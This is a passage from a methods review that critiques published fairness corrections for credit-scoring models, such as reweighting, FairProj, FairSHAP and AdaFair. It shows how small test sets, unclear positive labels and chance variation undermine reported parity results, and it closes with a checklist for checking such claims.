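In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) studied data imbalanced in both outcome and group. Their main dataset is an artificial version of real bank records, with fraud as the positive outcome. The training set has 900,000 rows but only 9,926 frauds, 1,332 of them by customers aged 50 or over.

Three of the four standard classifiers caught almost no fraud when trained on the original data. Balancing the age groups alone did not help, but balancing fraud and non-fraud cases raised the TPR to between 72% and 79%, with or without balanced age groups. The published precision for these models is misleading. Logistic regression's published precision of 77% is possible only if about half of the test cases are fraud. At the original fraud rate of 1.1%, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision below 4%.

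The study measured fairness as the share of older customers whom the model flags divided by the share of younger ones, and aimed for a ratio of 1. This goal differs from TPR parity. In these data, 3.5% of older customers and 1.0% of younger ones commit fraud, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have equal TPRs but a ratio of about 3.5.

Yalcin and colleagues then searched for the mixture of the four cells that best combined prediction and fairness. To save time, they searched with 5,000 rows and kept 1,000 of them for each test. At the original rates, 1,000 rows contain about 43 older customers, so flagging one more or one fewer changes the share of that group flagged by over two percentage points. The best mixture for logistic regression had a nearly perfect ratio of 1.001. On a larger test set, a tenth of the full dataset, the ratio fell to 0.231. A finer search produced ratios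 between 0.51 and 0.78 on the larger set, all outside the study's acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2. The researchers consider the decline acceptable, but the search appears to have overfitted to the few older customers in the small test sets.

### Balancing weight among positives during training

Boosting builds a model from many simple rules and gives more weight each round to the cases it still gets wrong. Weights the lender sets at the start can therefore drift out of balance. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes FairProj, a method that corrects the weights in every round. It makes the smallest change that brings the total weight on one group's positives within a set tolerance of the total on the other's. It trains the next rule on the corrected weights but uses the uncorrected ones to decide how much that rule counts in the final model.

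The researchers prove that this reduces each rule's accuracy by a limited amount. If a rule's accuracy on the corrected weights exceeds 50% by γ, its accuracy on the uncorrected weights exceeds 50% by at least γ − δ, where δ grows with the size of the correction. The model is guaranteed to keep improving as long as γ exceeds δ. In their test on census data, γ averaged 0.133 and δ averaged 0.326, so the guarantee did not apply, and training stopped after 10 rounds instead of 100. Even when it applies, the theorem does not guarantee equal TPRs, because it constrains the training weights and not the predictions.

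On German Credit, the average TPR gap over ten random splits was 9.7 points for ordinary boosting, 5.7 with Kamiran and Calders's weights and 4.6 with FairProj. FairProj's gap had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across splits, so the data do not show that it beats simple weights. A stricter tolerance raised FairProj's average gap to 6.3 points. If repayment is the positive outcome and the TPR is 88% in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points in test sets of this size. FairProj also stopped after 26 rounds on average, so its smaller gap may be partly due to a simpler model.

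Another method in the same comparison had a gap of exactly zero on every split and an accuracy of exactly 70.0%. Good loans make up 70% of the dataset, so that model almost certainly labelled everyone a good borrower.

### Weights, synthetic cases or more outcomes

A lender with at least a few hundred real positives in every cell can start with weights. They take little work to apply, they create no implausible borrowers, and anyone can check them. They are most useful when the groups differ mainly in base rates or sizes and the lender cannot use separate cutoffs. The lender should try several mixtures as well as full balancing, and count the extra repayers it would refuse under each. If the law allows separate cutoffs, they are a more direct way to reach a chosen TPR.

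Synthetic cases are worth trying if weights leave the boundary erratic and the cell has enough real people to show what typical positives look like. The lender should create them from the training data only, compare them with held-out real cases, and keep them only if they do better than weights on real borrowers. Little published evidence is available. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* concludes that the effect of oversampling on fairness between groups is unsettled. The comparative studies it found were all in health care, and all but one reported smaller disparities after oversampling.

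Reweighting, resampling and synthetic cases are not dependable when a group has only a few dozen defaulters, and the lender could not measure whether they had worked. It needs data on more defaulters from that group. Going from 30 defaulters to 120 would halve the sampling error, but if 10% of the group defaults, that takes about 900 more loans to its members. Older loans and records of how applicants repaid other debts can supply some of this data sooner. To learn about the people it normally refuses, a lender can approve a small random share of them, though this will lead to some extra defaults, which harm both the lender and those borrowers.

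## Judging results reported on credit datasets

Papers on fair credit scoring usually sum up each method with one number per dataset. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know which outcome counts as positive, which groups are compared, how many positives the test set contains for the group with fewer of them, and how many times the researchers split the data into training and test sets.

Papers often leave out some of these details, but a reader can usually work them out. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) applied three corrections to five public datasets. *FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) proposed a way of editing the training data. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues compared 22 models, 18 of them with a fairness correction. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) studied real US mortgages. The numbers of positives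 in the table are estimated from the size of each test set and the make-up of the full file.

| Study and data | Positive outcome | Groups | Positives tested, smaller cell | Splits | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and Yardimci, Taiwan, linear model | default (inferred) | women, men | 170 | 1 | ratio 0.727 | 0.906, 0.929, 1.355 |
| Cavus and Yardimci, German Credit, linear model | good credit (inferred) | coded as single men, all others | 60 | 1 | ratio 0.992 | 0.992, 1.017, 1.094 |
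| Bian, Taiwan | default (inferred) | women, men | 580 per split | 5 | 3.5 ± 2.1 points | 2.2 ± 1.6 |
| Bian, German Credit | unclear | coded by sex | 22 or 40 per split | 5 | 12.9 ± 5.9 points | 11.3 ± 7.8 |
| Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, German Credit | good credit | coded by sex | 60 | 1 | 1.6 to 9.4 points | 0 to 13.5 |
| Fang and colleagues, US mortgages | repayment | women, men | 700, if a fifth were tested | 5 | not reported | 1.3 ± 0.5 points |

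### Why one ratio moved and the other did not

Cavus and Yardimci divide one group's TPR by the other's, so parity is a ratio of 1. They accept anything from 0.80 to 1.25, a range based on the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. For the Taiwanese data, the ratio is women's TPR divided by men's, and the three corrections raised it by very different amounts:

- Reweighting raised it from 0.727 to 0.906.
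- Uniform resampling, which copies cases from under-represented groups, raised it to 0.929.
- Preferential resampling, which copies or deletes people close to the decision boundary, raised it to 1.355.

After the last correction, men's TPR was 74% of women's. The gap was about as large as before, but in the opposite direction.

The paper defines the positive label as the favourable decision, but its Taiwanese figures make sense only if the positive label means default. The uncorrected model gave women the positive label at 0.57 times the rate for men. If that label meant approval, the model would have refused at least 43% of women, although only about 21% of them default.

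The corrections overshoot because they aim to even out positive labels between groups, not TPRs. Women in this file default 0.86 times as often as men, so a perfect classifier would flag them 0.86 times as often. After preferential resampling, the linear model flagged them 1.14 times as often. The same correction overshot with boosted trees, where the ratio rose from 0.842 to 1.153, but not with a random forest, where it rose from 0.767 to 0.860.

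Chance could explain some of this, because the test set was small. Cavus and Yardimci used 7,000 of the 30,000 clients and tested on a quarter of those 7,000, which gives about 170 male and 220 female defaulters. A logistic regression on these data catches roughly 24% of defaulters, judging by the balanced accuracy that Gittlin reported. At that rate, a ratio of 0.727 means catching about 29% of male defaulters and 21% of female defaulters. The margin of error on that eight-point gap is about nine points, so even the uncorrected ratio is just compatible with parity. The change from 0.727 to 1.355 is better evidence, because both models scored the same people.

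The German results can't show whether the corrections work. The ratios started near 1 and stayed there, partly because the same gap between TPRs gives a ratio closer to 1 when both TPRs are high. A gap of eight points gives a ratio of 0.72 between TPRs of 21% and 29%, but 0.91 between 82% and 90%. The study reports only 36 adverse decisions among the 200 people in the test set, which suggests that good credit is the positive class and that the TPR is around 90%. The test set also has only about 60 repayers in the smaller group and 80 in the other. If both groups had a true TPR of 90%, chance alone would produce ratios from about 0.89 to 1.12. Every German result falls in that range except the boosted trees' starting ratio of 0.884. The groups also come from the file's faulty variable for sex and marital status.

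The same study found ratios between 0.983 and 1.013 on Give Me Some Credit, before and after every correction. About 93% of borrowers in that dataset repay, so the models probably approved nearly everyone. That would keep the ratios close to 1 even if the models caught defaulters at different rates in the two groups.

The clearest improvement was on a dataset of home equity borrowers, where the linear model's ratio fell from 1.331 to between 0.979 and 1.000. About half of the borrowers fell seriously behind, which gives nearly 900 positives in the test set. However, the groups are borrowers with short and long credit histories, and credit history length is not a protected trait.

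### What the column labelled EO contains

FairSHAP matches each person in the training data with a similar person from the other group who had the same outcome. It then finds the feature values that do the most to make the prediction depend on group membership and replaces them with the match's values. Bian trains boosted trees on the edited data and reports results under several headings, including EO.

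Bian's paper uses EO for equality of opportunity, which its appendix defines as the absolute TPR gap. Giang Thi Thu and her co-authors use EO for the same quantity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* instead uses EO for equalized odds, calculated as the average of the TPR and FPR differences. A model with a TPR gap of 2 percentage points and an FPR gap of 12 would score 0.02 on Bian's measure and 0.07 on the averaged one. It would score 0.14 in Giang Thi Thu and her co-authors' separate column for equalized odds, which adds the two gaps.

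For German Credit by sex, the table gives a gap of 0.129 ± 0.059 for the uncorrected model and 0.113 ± 0.078 for FairSHAP, where ± marks the standard deviation over five test folds. Dividing the standard deviations by √5 gives approximate standard errors of 2.6 and 3.5 percentage points for the two averages. If the errors are independent, the 1.6-point difference between the averages has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which is too large to show whether FairSHAP reduced the gap.

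In a control experiment in the same paper, Bian replaced about as many values as FairSHAP does, but chose them at random. The average gap was 0.097 ± 0.109, lower than with FairSHAP. There is no reason to expect random edits to make a model fairer, so a difference of this size can easily arise by chance.

It isn't clear that there was a gap to correct. The paper doesn't say which outcome is coded as positive in this file, though it calls people with that outcome "truly qualified", which suggests good credit. If good credit is positive, each fold contains about 40 repayers coded as women, and chance alone would produce an average gap of around 6 points. If default is positive, each fold contains about 22 defaulters coded as women, and the average gap from chance would be around 10 points. Every model in the German comparison was also less accurate, at 64.7% to 67.2%, than approving everyone,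 which would be right 70% of the time.

The Taiwanese result is more informative because each fold has about 580 male and 750 female defaulters. FairSHAP's average gap was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the uncorrected model. If the true gap were zero and the model caught between a third and a half of defaulters, chance alone would still produce an average measured gap of about 2 points. FairSHAP may have come close to parity, but just removing the sex column gave an average gap of 2.4 points.

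### Rankings that hold across datasets

Giang Thi Thu and colleagues single out AdaFair as the method that does well on all five of their datasets. AdaFair is a form of boosting that adjusts the weights in each round according to how unfair the model has been so far. They compare the methods using sex as the protected trait and a single split, with 30% of the data for testing.

| Dataset | Positive outcome | AdaFair's balanced accuracy | AdaFair's TPR gap | Smallest gap without correction |
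|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card approvals | approval | 85.8% | 2.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Taiwan cards | default | 64.6% | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Central Asian lender | good credit | 99.3% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| German Credit | good credit | 55.5% | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| PAKDD competition data | bad credit | 50.0% | 0 points | 0.9 points |

AdaFair had the highest balanced accuracy of all 22 models on the first three datasets, so its lead in prediction is fairly consistent. But it had no consistent lead in fairness, because at least one uncorrected model had an equal or smaller TPR gap on each of the four datasets where AdaFair did better than guessing. On the fifth, AdaFair gave every customer the same label.

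A TPR gap of exactly zero is a warning sign in this comparison. It appears on four of the five datasets, each time for a single model with a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. Three of those four models use learned fair representations, which re-encode the data to hide the protected trait. This method predicted poorly on every dataset, with a balanced accuracy that never exceeded 58%.

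Post-processing for equalized odds had no consistent effect. The researchers applied it to four models on each of five datasets. It narrowed the TPR gap in five of the 20 cases, widened it in eight and left it unchanged in seven. All five improvements came from the three larger datasets. On the two smaller ones, German Credit (1,000 usable records) and the card approvals (678), it widened the gap in five of eight cases. Small samples are a likely reason, as they are for the corrections that failed on new data in tests by Agrawal and colleagues.

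The German test set has about 60 repayers coded as women, so the margin of error at a TPR of 80% is about 12 percentage points. Only two of the 22 German gaps exceed that margin, so ranking the methods by these gaps mostly reflects noise. The near-perfect results for the Central Asian lender are also doubtful. Accuracy above 99% is rare in credit scoring, and one of the inputs is called a score, so the outcome may partly repeat information already in the inputs.

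### Larger samples with real borrowers

Recent studies of large lending datasets deserve more weight than benchmarks with 1,000 people, although most of these studies measure disparities without testing a correction. The largest, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), links credit bureau records to census and tax data for over 25 million people and uses self-reported race from the census.

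At a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people aged 35 to 42 became at least 90 days late on a debt or bill within four years, compared with 47% of white people. The score therefore underestimates Black borrowers' risk. Among people who avoided such a delinquency, white people had an average starting score of 735 and Black people 660. Lenders usually class scores above 660 as prime, so lenders who used that cutoff for everyone would refuse a much larger share of Black than white borrowers who would have avoided such a delinquency.

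Both findings are accurate. They are a real example of the conflict Kleinberg and colleagues proved between calibration and equal average scores. Lowering Black borrowers' scores to correct the first disparity would make the second larger. The outcome covers unpaid phone, electricity and medical bills as well as loan default.

How researchers determine race can change the result. A study by the company behind the score inferred race from ZIP codes and found no racial bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that finding and traced the disagreement mainly to the use of ZIP codes. Boddupalli also cites a 2020 result that post-processing corrections for equalized odds quickly become less effective when group labels contain errors.

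In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. They had to infer borrowers' race and gender because US lenders generally may not collect them outside mortgage lending. A model built from the platform's own inputs underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups.

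Coots and colleagues estimate that adding race and gender to the model would fix the calibration but lower Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points. They did not calculate true positive rates, but some of the newly refused Black applicants would probably have repaid, so better calibration would probably lower the group's true positive rate for repayment. Using race and gender in this way would be illegal.

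The mortgage study by Fang and colleagues comes closest to a large test of a fairness correction on data that records a protected trait. They matched public mortgage records, which include gender, to repayment data from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans. The matched data had 9,195 loans from 2018 with a reported gender. Among these, 93.1% of women's loans and 93.2% of men's did not default, and such similar base rates remove one common cause of a gap between groups. A logistic regression with a fairness constraint had an average disparity of 1.3 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

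The reported result is close to parity, but the study does not report the disparity without the constraint, so it can't show that the constraint reduced it. The study calls its measure equalised odds but describes equal error rates among people with a positive outcome, which is equal opportunity. If a fifth of the loans were used for testing, a model with exact parity would show an average gap of nearly 2 points by chance.

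The same test set would contain only about 50 women who defaulted. With default as the positive outcome, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so the study offers little evidence on whether the model identifies male and female defaulters at equal rates. The data also cover only approved loans.

Equal TPRs don't show what refused applicants would have to change to be approved. Fang and colleagues found that the women their model refused were further from approval than the men, even when the model met common fairness criteria. The difference varied widely between runs. Cavus and Yardimci found that the average difference between groups in distance from approval rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121 with reweighting and to 0.0125 with uniform resampling, on their scale. They compared at most 50 refused people per group in each dataset, and in German Credit the two groups had only 14 and 22.

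### Checking a claim of parity

A fairness correction can do harm when the original gap between groups is small. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested group-specific cutoffs in eight evaluations, including LendingClub loans by income and US government-backed farm loans by type of business. The main measure was the gap in positive prediction rates. The cutoffs widened this gap in three of the four cases where it had been below 5 percentage points. They narrowed it in nine of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points. In the other five, they narrowed it when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs on held-out data.

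These checks would catch most of the problems described above:

1. Count the actual positives in each group's test set, after stating which outcome is positive. Bian's German folds contain 200 people each, but perhaps only 22 of the relevant defaulters.

2. Test on people whose data played no part in training the model, setting the cutoffs or choosing between methods.

3. Report both TPRs as well as the gap. The scores that Fang and colleagues report suggest that their constrained model approves only about 71% of people who repay. A disparity of 1.3 points does not reveal that.

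4. Show each group's FPR and precision. In the comparison by Giang Thi Thu and her co-authors, one post-processing method cut a German model's TPR gap from 6.1 points to 1.2, but its FPR gap rose from 10 points to 31. Elzayn and Goldin found the same kind of shift on German Credit as on reoffending data.

5. Compare the improvement with how much the uncorrected model varies across splits and random seeds. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which tested popular methods on a large collection of datasets, found that they often changed fairness and performance scores by no more than 0.01 compared with an uncorrected logistic regression. A change that small means little if the uncorrected model's gap moves by several points from one split to the next.
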